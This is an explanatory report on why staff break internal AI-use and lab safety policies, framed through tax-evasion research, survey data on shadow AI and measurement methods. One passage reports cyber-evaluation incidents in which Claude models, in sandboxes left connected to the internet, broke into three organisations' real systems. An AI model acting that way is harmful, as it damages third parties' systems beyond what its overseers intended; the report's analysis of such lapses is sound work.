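# Designing internal AI safety policies that people follow when violations are common

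## What are internal AI policies, and how is breaking them like evading tax?

An internal AI policy is a rule an organisation sets for its own people on using, building, testing or running artificial intelligence (AI). It may be a line about chatbots in the staff handbook, a checklist that engineers complete before a test, or a company's public promise about its own conduct. Organisations write these rules because AI tools can leak confidential data and produce errors that nobody catches, and because the most capable models can do damage on other people's computers. Surveys suggest that a large share of staff break the rules on AI tools, often without punishment. Rules broken in this way pose much the same problem as a tax that many people evade.

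Two kinds of organisation write these policies, AI labs and deployers. An AI lab is a company that develops advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or a government department, that uses AI systems in its work without having built the underlying models. Labs need a deployer's rules as well as their own, because their accountants and recruiters use chatbots much as a bank's staff do.

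### Three kinds of rule

Staff-use rules govern which AI tools people may use at work and what they may put into them. The BC Public Service's *Policy on the use of generative AI* forbids employees of the Canadian province of British Columbia from putting confidential information, including personal information, into public tools like ChatGPT. They may put it into Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the province has under contract, if they log in with their government account. Pasting a citizen's file into a chatbot can therefore be ordinary work or a breach, depending on the chatbot and the account.

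Some employers have stricter rules. In GitLab's *AI in Developer Experience*, a page of the software company's public handbook, staff promise not to paste customer data or unreleased feature details into AI tools outside the company's boundaries. GitLab's *AI tool selection* also bans entering customers' personal data into Claude, even though the company has approved that chatbot for general work.

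Many breaches of staff-use rules involve shadow AI, meaning AI tools that people use for work without their organisation's approval. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes the people responsible as authorised insiders who typically mean no harm. Shadow AI and rule-breaking overlap but are not the same. A GitLab employee who pastes a customer's password into the approved chatbot breaks a rule without using shadow AI. And if an employer has no AI policy, staff who use AI don't break one, but their use still counts as shadow AI under the definition in *Manage unapproved AI use*, the Australian Government's guide for employers.

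Operating procedures cover how engineers build, test and run the models themselves, so they matter mostly inside labs and the firms that test models for them. For example, a lab may test whether a new model could help a hacker by asking it to break into computers inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have no internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. Anthropic follows the same practice internally. An engineer who skipped the check would usually save a little time without anything going wrong.

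Company-level commitments bind the lab as a whole. A lab publishes them in a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and its measures against them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI was preparing a new version by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

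Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but some of their content has since become law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document explaining how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements. But a framework mixes firm commitments with looser ones. Anthropic, for instance, describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. Missing one of these targets is a violation only if the company fails to report it.

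### Following the rule and owning up

An organisation wants its people to follow the rule (compliance) and to say so when they haven't (honest reporting). Anthropic covers both in one commitment, which is to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or else track and report noteworthy deviations.

Anthropic provided an early example of such reporting in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own framework. The company judged that this and a few similar lapses posed minimal risk. Disclosing them was also unlikely to do it much harm, so the episode is weak evidence of what a lab would do about a lapse that would be damaging to admit.

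Honest reporting also covers incidents, which are events in which an AI system or its use caused harm or nearly did, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, requires staff to report security incidents, including accidental and suspected ones. In the most severe circumstances, staff who fail to report can be dismissed.

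A measure that improves compliance can also discourage honest reporting. The obvious example is a sanction, which is any penalty an organisation imposes for a violation, from a warning to dismissal.

Suppose an analyst at an insurance company pastes a list of customers into a public chatbot to tidy up the formatting, and realises her mistake an hour later. If she tells the security team at once, they can delete the conversation, ask the chatbot's provider to erase the data and warn the customers. If she says nothing, the breach has a 5% chance of being discovered. When the penalty is a written warning, she may well report herself because she feels responsible, even though she would probably have escaped the warning by keeping quiet. But if the penalty is dismissal, reporting herself turns a 5% risk of losing her job into a certainty, and only an unusually conscientious analyst would do it.

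Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when the penalty is a warning, 20 employees across the whole firm paste customer data into public chatbots each year, and 15 of them report it. The firm then announces that it will dismiss anyone who does this. Now only 10 employees a year do it, but just one reports it. Unreported leaks, which the security team has no early chance to contain, have risen from five to nine. Whether the firm is better off depends on how much of the harm a prompt report can undo. Its managers may not realize that it could be worse off, because the reported breaches they see have fallen from 15 to one.

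Organisations can weaken this link between the sanction and the silence in two ways. An amnesty is a limited period in which people can disclose past violations with little or no sanction. Standing leniency is a permanent promise of a lower sanction for people who report their own violations. Standing leniency would cover the analyst at any time, whereas an amnesty would help her only if she made her mistake before the period closed. DWP's policy instead threatens people who stay silent, but the threat affects only staff who think someone might find out.

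People also stay quiet because they fear retaliation, meaning adverse treatment for reporting a concern. Retaliation differs from a sanction, which is a response to the breach rather than to the report. The difference is clear enough when someone reports a colleague or a boss, but much less clear when the analyst reports herself. If her manager gives her a poor review six months later, she probably won't know whether it is a sanction or retaliation.

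### The comparison with tax evasion

Tax authorities have long faced a version of this problem. Most tax evaders are ordinary people who each hide a modest amount. The evader keeps the money, while the loss is spread so thinly across everyone who depends on public spending that no single person notices it. Tax authorities can audit only a small share of the population each year, and they rely on taxpayers' own returns for much of their information.

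Staff-use rules share each of these features. Many people break them, and most mean well. They gain time or produce better work, and the Australian Government lists unmet need and time pressure among the usual reasons for shadow AI. The harm falls on customers, who may never learn that their data are on another company's servers. No security team reads everything that staff type, so employers rely on asking them. DWP, for instance, requires staff to declare their use of AI tools on request, for example to answer a freedom of information request.

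Breaking an AI policy is also like evading tax in that some violations are easier to hide than others. In *Tax Morale*, a review of research on why people pay tax, Luttmer and Singhal (2014) point out that American employees have little scope to evade tax on wages, because their employer reports the same wages to the government and a mismatch would almost certainly show. There is no such second record of a plumber's cash earnings. Similarly, an employer can log the prompts employees type into an approved tool through a work account, but has no such record of what they type into their personal phones on the train home. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, says that organisations cannot block all possible AI tools and should aim to reduce shadow AI rather than eliminate it.

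Research on tax also supplies much of the vocabulary. Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a given violation and acts on it. Staff act on what they believe this chance to be, which can differ a good deal from the actual chance. Deterrence is compliance that comes from expecting detection and a sanction. The standard economic model of tax evasion is a model of deterrence, in which a self-interested taxpayer weighs the tax saved against the chance and size of the penalty.

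Tax morale refers to the other reasons people have for paying, such as duty, a sense that the system is fair, or the knowledge that their neighbours pay. Luttmer and Singhal also use the term for cases where people misjudge the odds of detection. They argue that morale and enforcement are hard to separate. If a government makes no effort to collect a tax, people may conclude that paying it does not matter, and their sense of duty may weaken along with their fear of being caught. Staff could draw the same conclusion about an AI rule that nobody has enforced.

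A related idea is legitimacy, which is the belief among the people bound by a rule that its makers are entitled to set it and that they apply it fairly. Employees can think a ban on public chatbots is sensible but not legitimate, for instance if they know that the executives who signed it use public chatbots themselves.

### Where the comparison fails

An employer can monitor people more closely than a tax office can, and can dismiss them. GitLab monitors its laptops for security during both professional and personal use, where local law allows. It checks compliance through automated reports and audits, and can dismiss people who break its acceptable-use policy. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI systems to search them for signs of trouble.

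An employer can also redesign the work so that the violation becomes difficult or pointless. Some violations that seem to call for heavier sanctions are better addressed by providing a better tool. British Columbia, for example, gave its staff a chatbot that can accept confidential information. Anthropic is building controls that prevent employees from accidentally running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with some independence) under weaker safeguards than the company intends. Tax withholding works similarly, because the employer deducts the tax before the worker receives the money. But withholding doesn't cover the plumber's cash payments, and most employers have more freedom to change how their staff work than a tax office has to change how a trade operates.

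On the other hand, an engineer who finds the monitoring insulting can take a job elsewhere, whereas few people emigrate over an audit. The engineers with the most offers are often the ones the employer least wants to lose, and this limits how harsh it can be. People who leave can also raise safety concerns in public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts that forbid criticism of the company, in ways that would discourage former employees from doing so.

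A deeper difference is who gains. When someone evades tax, the tax office loses money, so it has a strong reason to look for evasion. When an employee uses a forbidden chatbot to finish a report in half the time, the employer benefits from the faster work. The risk falls largely on customers, and the employer may never suffer any consequences. Such an employer can sincerely want the rule and still have little desire to learn how often people break it. AI labs face the same conflict across the whole company. Anthropic, for example, concedes that work towards its safety goals can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

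The enforcers may be violators as well. DWP makes line managers responsible for acting on breaches, which is the usual arrangement but works poorly if the manager is using the same chatbot. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders at Australian infrastructure operators, and one participant admitted to having prepared a technical report with shadow AI. The same concern applies to the leaders of AI labs. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, labs should have internal controls strong enough to restrain everyone, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone.

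The comparison with tax evasion breaks down almost completely for safety frameworks, because the company bound by the rules also wrote them and can change them. After missing its three-month deadline in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one risked rushed and lower-quality evaluations. That may well have been the right decision, but a taxpayer who files late can't change the filing deadline.

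Finally, a single violation of a lab's operating procedures can do severe harm, whereas one false tax return makes no difference to a national budget, and a tax office with 99% compliance would be doing well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left test environments connected to the internet. The company had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs caused the damage, and the earliest dated from April.

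If engineers had checked the sandbox before 99% of those runs, about 1,400 would still have gone ahead unchecked, so the average compliance rate is a nearly useless measure of safety for a rule of this kind. Deterrence is also less useful here, because neither firm knew that the connection was open. No one had weighed a private gain against the chance of a penalty, so a heavier penalty would have given nobody a reason to act differently.

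## How common are violations, and how often are they punished?

Almost every published figure on violations of AI policies concerns rules for how staff use AI, and most rely on workers' reports of their own behavior. The share of workers who report breaking the rules ranges from about a quarter to more than three quarters, depending on whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question. AI labs appear not to have published comparable figures for their own staff. The closest is Anthropic's review of its 141,006 test runs, which counted harmful runs rather than skipped checks.

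### The main surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Its workplace findings come from the more than 32,000 respondents who had jobs. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded the research, but the researchers, at the University of Melbourne, ran the study independently.

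Software companies commissioned the other surveys in the table. *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* comes from PagerDuty, which sells tools for handling IT failures, and *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) comes from Okta, which sells login security. *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) comes from WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary whose software guides staff through workplace applications. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* is the source of the 71% figure that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited in September 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

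| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Used AI at work in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
| PagerDuty | Office workers who have used AI for work, from a sample of 1,250 in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million and outside IT and technology roles (April 2026) | Used AI tools at work despite believing that company policy did not allow them | 66% |
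| Okta | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries, all recent AI users (March 2026) | Ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security | 52% |
| WalkMe | 2,050 office and hybrid workers in 14 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (early 2026) | Used unapproved AI tools in the past 30 days | 45% |
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees (October 2025) | Used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |

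Only the surveys by Gillespie and colleagues and by PagerDuty asked about breaking a rule. The other three asked about shadow AI, which is not a violation where the employer has no AI policy. In the Melbourne study, 34% of employees said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and another 19% didn't know whether it had one.

PagerDuty's wording is the best of the five for studying compliance, because it covers only tools that people thought were prohibited. But Okta found that 57% of knowledge workers considered their employer's AI policy unclear, hard to find or non-existent. So some of PagerDuty's self-declared violators may have broken no rule, and other respondents may have broken one without realising it and answered no.

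In the Melbourne study, 44% of people said they had broken a policy, 13% rarely and 31% sometimes or more often. Slightly more (48%) said they had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public AI tool, so either some employers allow this or some employees don't consider it a breach.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that conduct of this kind was more common in organisations that ban generative AI (67%) or have a policy guiding its use (56%) than in those with no policy (33%). They suggest that bans may therefore be ineffective. This is weak evidence, because the figures cover only employees who use AI. The sample excludes employees who use no AI because they obey a ban, so it overrepresents those who ignore the ban.

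This study is also the source of two figures for concealment, 57% and 61%. In it, 61% of employees said they had avoided revealing that they used AI in their work, and 55% said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. The 57% figure covers both behaviours. It is presumably some kind of average, because the share of employees who did at least one of the two can't be lower than 61%. Neither behaviour is a violation unless the employer requires staff to disclose their use of AI.

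### Why the figures differ so much

In a 2025 WalkMe survey that SAP (2025) published, 78% of employees admitted to using unapproved AI tools. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 45% did. These figures are not evidence of a fall, because the surveys differed in whom they covered and what they asked. The 2025 survey covered only Americans who use AI in their jobs, and the 78% was not limited to the past 30 days. The 2026 survey included people who never use AI, about a third of the workforce. Excluding them raises the 45% to roughly 67%.

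Violation rates also depend heavily on whether a survey counts any use of unapproved tools or only regular use. Okta's figure is 52% for any use but 24% for regular use. The 52% includes both employees who tried a forbidden chatbot once and those who paste client emails into it every morning, who are a much bigger problem. Microsoft's figures fall less steeply, from 71% who had ever used unapproved tools to 51% who did so every week.

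Rates of unapproved AI use also vary by population. At the low end, *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned. Okta found unapproved use among 67% of American workers and 31% of French workers, though the French figure probably rests on only about 50 people.

The sponsors have an interest in high numbers, since each sells something that a worried employer might buy. Microsoft's announcement, for example, quotes the head of its UK business saying that "only enterprise-grade AI" provides both the functionality staff want and the security organisations need. A sponsor can get a high number without falsifying anything, by surveying only people who use AI and asking whether they have ever used an unapproved tool.

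According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) from Verizon, the American telecoms company, 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, "authorized or not", up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described this as a tripling in the use of unapproved AI, and the figure has been widely reported. But it does not measure unapproved use, because it also counts employees who use AI with permission, such as the staff of a bank that gave everyone an approved chatbot.

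Unapproved use probably did rise. In the Verizon report, 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. If that share holds for regular users, about 30% of employees regularly used AI through a non-corporate account, up from a little over 10%. This is a rough estimate, and some of this use may have been approved, since some employers allow personal accounts.

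### Do violators get away with it?

The surveys seem to disagree about how often violations are punished. PagerDuty found that among people who had used AI tools they believed were off limits, 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action, and 53% had received informal feedback or guidance. But *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) reports WalkMe's finding that only 21% of workers had ever been warned about AI policy, even though 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using shadow AI.

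Most of the disagreement disappears when the two percentages have the same base. PagerDuty's 48% is a share of violators, whereas WalkMe's 21% is a share of all workers, including those who have never used AI. Of every 100 workers in WalkMe's survey, about 33 have never used AI, which leaves 67. If PagerDuty's rates apply to them, 66% of the 67, or about 44, have knowingly used a forbidden tool, and 48% of those 44, or about 21, have faced formal consequences.

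The exact match is partly luck, because the two companies surveyed different countries and kinds of firm, and a worker could have been warned about AI policy without having broken it. WalkMe's results also suggest that 48% is near the top of the plausible range. If 45% of workers used unapproved tools in the past month, at least 45% have used them at some time. Even if all of the 21% who received a warning had used unapproved tools, fewer than half of the workers who have used them have ever been warned.

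Perhaps a third to a half of violators have had at least a warning, but individual violations are probably still rarely punished. Someone who uses a forbidden chatbot once a week for a year and receives one warning has faced a consequence for about one violation in 50. The chance of punishment per violation is what matters to an employee deciding whether to paste in one more document. The surveys also provide little information on how severe the consequences were, since PagerDuty's 48% combines warnings with disciplinary action.

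Direct evidence on how often violations are punished comes from outside ordinary employment. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied paid research participants on the website Prolific. The researchers collected donated chat histories from 408 participants who used ChatGPT weekly and matched the chats to records of 712,930 submissions. In 60 cases with a payment decision, a participant had used ChatGPT on a study whose instructions prohibited AI, and the participant was paid every time.

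These people broke an explicit rule and nothing happened to them, but with no refusals in 60 cases, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5%. Workers on Prolific are also strangers working from home, and an employer who sees its staff every day would probably catch more violations.

### Asking people who would rather not say

Survey respondents may also be unwilling to admit breaking rules. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their figures may be too low for this reason, even though their survey was anonymous.

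Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to detect underreporting by asking 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students are one another's peers, the two figures should be roughly equal if both were accurate. When the researchers asked students to explain the gap, many cited shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago.

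The students' explanation is plausible, but the study can't show how much of the gap comes from under-reporting. The public broadcaster KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. Similar caution applies to the Melbourne study, where 63% of employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately and 47% said they had done so themselves, because many employees can know about the same colleague's misuse.

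A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing who did it. Suppose a firm randomly divides 1,000 employees into two groups of 500. Each person in the first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last Monday", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those three statements plus a fourth, "In the past 30 days I put customer data into a chatbot the company hasn't approved."

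If the first group's average is 1.40 and the second group's is 1.65, an estimated 25% of employees have put customer data into an unapproved chatbot. Because the firm formed the groups at random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both, so the difference of 0.25 comes from the fourth statement. Only an answer of "four" reveals that a particular employee has done this, so the firm should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

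This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With typical answers to the harmless statements, the margin of error in the example is about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be from 14% to 36%. Asking all 1,000 employees directly would give a margin of under three points if they told the truth. A firm with 200 employees would learn almost nothing from a list experiment.

The method also assumes that the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that people report their totals honestly. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies list experiments to AI models, sets out both assumptions.

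Sehgal and colleagues ran a list experiment of this kind alongside their study of chat histories. Of 504 Prolific workers who answered a direct question, 11.3% said they had used an AI tool to help complete a study. Another 1,996 workers answered lists instead, and the estimate from their totals was 14.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that the extra privacy made people more candid.

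Yet 68.4% of the people who donated their chat histories had used ChatGPT on at least one study. All the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63% of the workers in the survey. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the surveyed workers had used AI on a study, which is three times the estimate from the lists.

Embarrassment is unlikely to explain most of that gap, because the lists should have removed much of it. A better explanation may be that people forgot, since the donors had completed about 1,750 submissions each and ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of them. The software that classified the chats may also have made mistakes, and with so many submissions per person, even a low error rate would wrongly count some people as users.

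An employer would therefore do better to ask whether workers have broken a rule in the past month than whether they have ever broken it, however private the method. It should also ask how often they broke it, because the number of people who have broken a rule can be a poor guide to the number of violations. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

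Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people by adding chance to their answers. Each employee rolls a die in private. Those who roll a one say "yes" whatever the truth, those who roll a six say "no", and everyone else answers honestly. A violator then says "yes" with a probability of 5/6, and a non-violator with a probability of 1/6. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) gives the general formula for the expected share of "yes" answers:

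$$\lambda \pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

Here λ is the true share of violators, π₁ is the chance that a violator says "yes", and π₀ is the chance that a non-violator does. If 40% of employees say "yes", then λ is (0.40 − 0.167) / (0.833 − 0.167), or 35%. With 1,000 employees, the margin of error is under five points, much smaller than the list experiment's.

But the die protects people less well. In this example, someone who says "yes" has a 73% chance of being a violator, and a nervous employee may work that out. An innocent employee who rolls a one may also refuse to confess to something she hasn't done. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) warns that techniques for reducing this kind of bias can fail because they confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

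### Device logs and random audits

Device logs don't depend on anyone's honesty or memory, and they can correct managers' impressions. WalkMe's logs from more than 60 organisations recorded an average of 80 AI tools in use, while the executives in its survey estimated 21.

But logs don't cover personal devices, which half of the respondents in PagerDuty's survey had used to do work with AI. A record that someone opened a chatbot also doesn't show whether they pasted in a customer's file or asked for a synonym.

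Logs can miss violations even on the employer's own machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program that scans Windows computers every hour for unapproved AI agents. In a small test with 12 artificial agents on one computer, it found every agent in most runs. But a single scan had about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that worked intermittently, and the program missed agents that ran only briefly. Repeated scans would eventually find an agent that someone uses every day, so logs of this kind are better for identifying habitual violators than for counting violations.

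Random audits are the most promising way to measure both violations and detection. Tax authorities estimate evasion by examining a random sample of returns in detail, including returns nobody suspected. An employer could do the same with working days. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who each work 20 days a month. Its auditors pick 200 of those 20,000 working days at random, examine the logs and the work, and ask the employees what they did. They find a violation on 10 of those days, or 5%, which implies about 1,000 days with a violation each month.

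If the security team had dealt with 10 such days that month through its normal work, the detection probability would be about 1%. Because the sample is so small, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2%. The auditors would also miss violations on personal phones unless employees admitted to them. Employees are more likely to admit them if the firm promises not to punish violations the audit finds.

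## Why do people break AI rules they know about?

PagerDuty's survey found that people who break AI rules often know they are doing it. Research points to four main causes: following the rule takes time, the approved tools are worse than the forbidden ones, managers tolerate or reward the violation, and people have excuses they find convincing. Each cause calls for a different remedy. For instance, a better approved chatbot won't help much if managers want employees to take shortcuts.

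Much of this research predates AI chatbots and concerns rules on passwords, memory sticks and other office security. It probably carries over well to rules on how staff use AI, which also require busy people to protect data in ways that interfere with their work. It is less certain to apply to AI labs' operating procedures, because none of these studies included engineers who build and test frontier models.

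### The rule costs time

Most rules take some effort to follow, and people will put in only so much. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't comply with security policies. It found that employees weigh the personal burden of complying against the benefit to them. People comply up to a threshold and cut corners beyond it, so the effect of a new rule depends on how much effort the existing rules take.

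Suppose an analyst will put up with 20 minutes a week of work on AI rules. Her employer asks her to remove customers' names from anything she pastes into a chatbot, which takes 12 minutes a week, and to label documents she wrote with its help, which takes eight. She does both. The employer then asks her to log every prompt, which takes 10 minutes. This seemingly harmless rule takes her over her limit, so she has to drop something. She may well stop removing the names, and so expose customer data, because that task is the most tedious of the three and nobody sees whether she does it.

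The budget is a metaphor, and 17 interviews can't show how large it is or how much it varies from person to person. The reasoning can also become circular, because a manager can explain any violation afterwards by saying the budget had run out. The idea is most useful to an organisation that estimates the burden of its rules before adding another.

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) draws on interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Yet 47 said following the prescribed security measures slowed their work, and 38 had sometimes devised their own solutions because IT support was slow. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime.

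Many of these employees replaced the official precaution with one of their own. For example, one who had no encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary stick and deleted them afterwards. Kirlappos and his co-authors call this shadow security, meaning the measures that security-conscious employees invent when they think they can't follow the official policy. Similarly, a recruiter who has no approved chatbot might replace applicants' names with initials before pasting their CVs into a public one, but an applicant's job title and employer may still be enough to identify them.

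The employees volunteered in response to a company newsletter invitation that the head of information security had encouraged them to accept, so they may have been more conscientious than their colleagues. The interviewers also did not press anyone to confess to violations. The true number who used workarounds was therefore probably higher than the number counted.

Even when a ban on an AI tool takes no effort to obey, it can slow people down, because they lose the time the tool would have saved. In a survey of health professionals by Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells AI tools for health care, half of the respondents gave faster workflows as a reason for using unauthorised AI. People lose more time to a ban as the tools improve. A ban on a chatbot is easy to accept when the chatbot saves ten minutes a week, but harder once it can do a day's work.

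### The approved tool is worse

Employees may have a reason to use unapproved AI tools if the approved ones don't fully meet their needs. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 American employees by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site. 52% said that their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said that those tools fully met their needs. The article leaves unclear whether the 33% is a share of all employees surveyed or only of those with approved tools. Among employees with approved tools, the share whose needs were not fully met would be about 37% in the first case and 67% in the second.

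People seem to break AI rules more often to save time than to get a better tool, at least in health care. Among experienced health professionals who had used unapproved tools, Wolters Kluwer found that 42% did so to work faster, 29% out of curiosity and 23% because the tools worked better than the approved ones. These figures come from about 100 people at most, since the survey reached 518 people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, and nearly 20% admitted to unauthorised use. Providing an approved tool as good as the public ones would do little to stop people who use unapproved tools out of curiosity.

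A tool that suits most staff can be unusable for others. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals between May 2024 and February 2025. Many use a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. One participant said that searching 1,000 lines of code for an error, character by character, could take a whole day, whereas ChatGPT could point to the missing parentheses at once. Another participant's company had built its own version of ChatGPT for staff, but it was inaccessible to him.

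Eight of the participants worked, or had worked, at companies that banned generative AI, and five of them admitted to using it secretly. Some used a personal laptop instead of their work computer. One described the choice as either hiding the use and keeping the job or obeying and being slower. These people gain more from AI than most of their colleagues do, so five out of eight can't be used to estimate how often employees in general break bans. But the interviews are good evidence that the same ban can burden one employee far more than another.

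Even employees with an approved tool often use others too. Canale and Soulis also cite the Melbourne study's finding that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided. At least 12% must therefore have used both.

### Managers tolerate it or reward it

In the Cybernews survey, 57% of employees who used unapproved tools said their direct managers knew about and supported it. (The Journal of Accountancy's wording could also mean 57% of those who had put sensitive information into such tools.) Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools themselves. But only 10% of all employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, and 16% said their company actively encouraged it, so some of the managers were probably supporting conduct that broke no rule.

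Managers have an obvious motive to tolerate rule violations. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that line managers were complicit in shadow security because, like their staff, they valued productivity more than the official measures. The company they studied also left much of its security to these managers without preparing them. Fifty-seven employees said they learned what security required through discussion with their manager or colleagues, but none of the three managers in the study had received security training.

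New staff can learn to break a rule as part of learning the job. One employee recalled that the first trick anyone taught him was to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so that the company's filter would let it through. Similarly, a team leader might show a new recruit the unapproved chatbot that everyone actually uses.

A manager may also tolerate a violation because it seems harmless and the results are good. Cha and colleagues interviewed a software professional who occasionally supervises other employees and had knowingly ignored forbidden AI use several times. This person planned to continue doing so as long as colleagues used AI responsibly and their work improved.

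Managers can reward a violation without knowing about it. Suppose a manager sets deadlines by the pace of the fastest person on the team, who uses a forbidden chatbot. Her colleagues must use it too or fall behind, even though the manager has never mentioned AI. Reminding the team of the policy would accomplish little unless the manager also changed the deadlines.

### Excuses people accept

People can agree with a rule and still break it if they have an excuse that spares them guilt. Criminologists call this neutralisation. Siponen and Vance (2010) applied the idea to security rules in *Neutralization* by asking people about imaginary violations. In one scenario, a manager copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, to an unencrypted memory stick so he can work while travelling. He knows the company forbids this and recently reprimanded someone for it.

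Respondents estimated how likely they were to do as Pekka did, and rated their agreement with six kinds of excuse. For each kind, the table gives an invented AI example and the correlation between agreeing with the excuse and intending to break the rule. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Excuse | How it might sound with an AI rule | Correlation with intention |
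|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "The client needed the report tonight." | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | "With that deadline I had no choice." | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I follow all the other rules." | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | "Nobody will ever look at what I pasted." | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The people who wrote this don't understand AI." | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody explained the policy to me." | 0.34 |

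Fear of sanctions and shame had a much weaker relationship with intention, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.30. The study is weak evidence that excuses matter more than penalties, because respondents answered every question in the same questionnaire and some of the questions are similar. Anyone who expects to copy the database will naturally agree that it is all right to break a policy to get a job done, so the excuse may follow from the intention rather than cause it.

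The questions about formal sanctions covered what would happen if management found out. They did not measure how likely people thought they were to get caught, so a weak correlation does not show how much that likelihood matters.

Breaking AI rules may be unusually easy to excuse, because the technology is new and few people understand how it handles their data. IT Brew's *Shadow AI still a problem* reports a PagerDuty finding that 72% of office professionals think they understand how to use AI better than their IT teams do. Some are probably right, which makes "I know better than IT" a more persuasive excuse.

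Other excuses rest on mistaken beliefs. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 Europeans who used ChatGPT at work and tested their knowledge of how it stores and processes data. On average, they answered 36% of the questions correctly, and nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise personal information. An employee who believes this will see little harm in leaving a customer's name in a prompt, and her excuse may be sincere.

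Participants whose organisations had an AI policy knew slightly more than those without one, but still got fewer than 40% of the answers right. They also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. The survey can't show whether a policy makes people comply, because it measured use rather than violations and, like the Melbourne figures, covered only people who use AI.

People need an excuse for breaking a rule only while they still see it as a violation. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can stop seeing its violations that way, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She used NASA's records, investigators' interviews and her own interviews to explain why the agency launched the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

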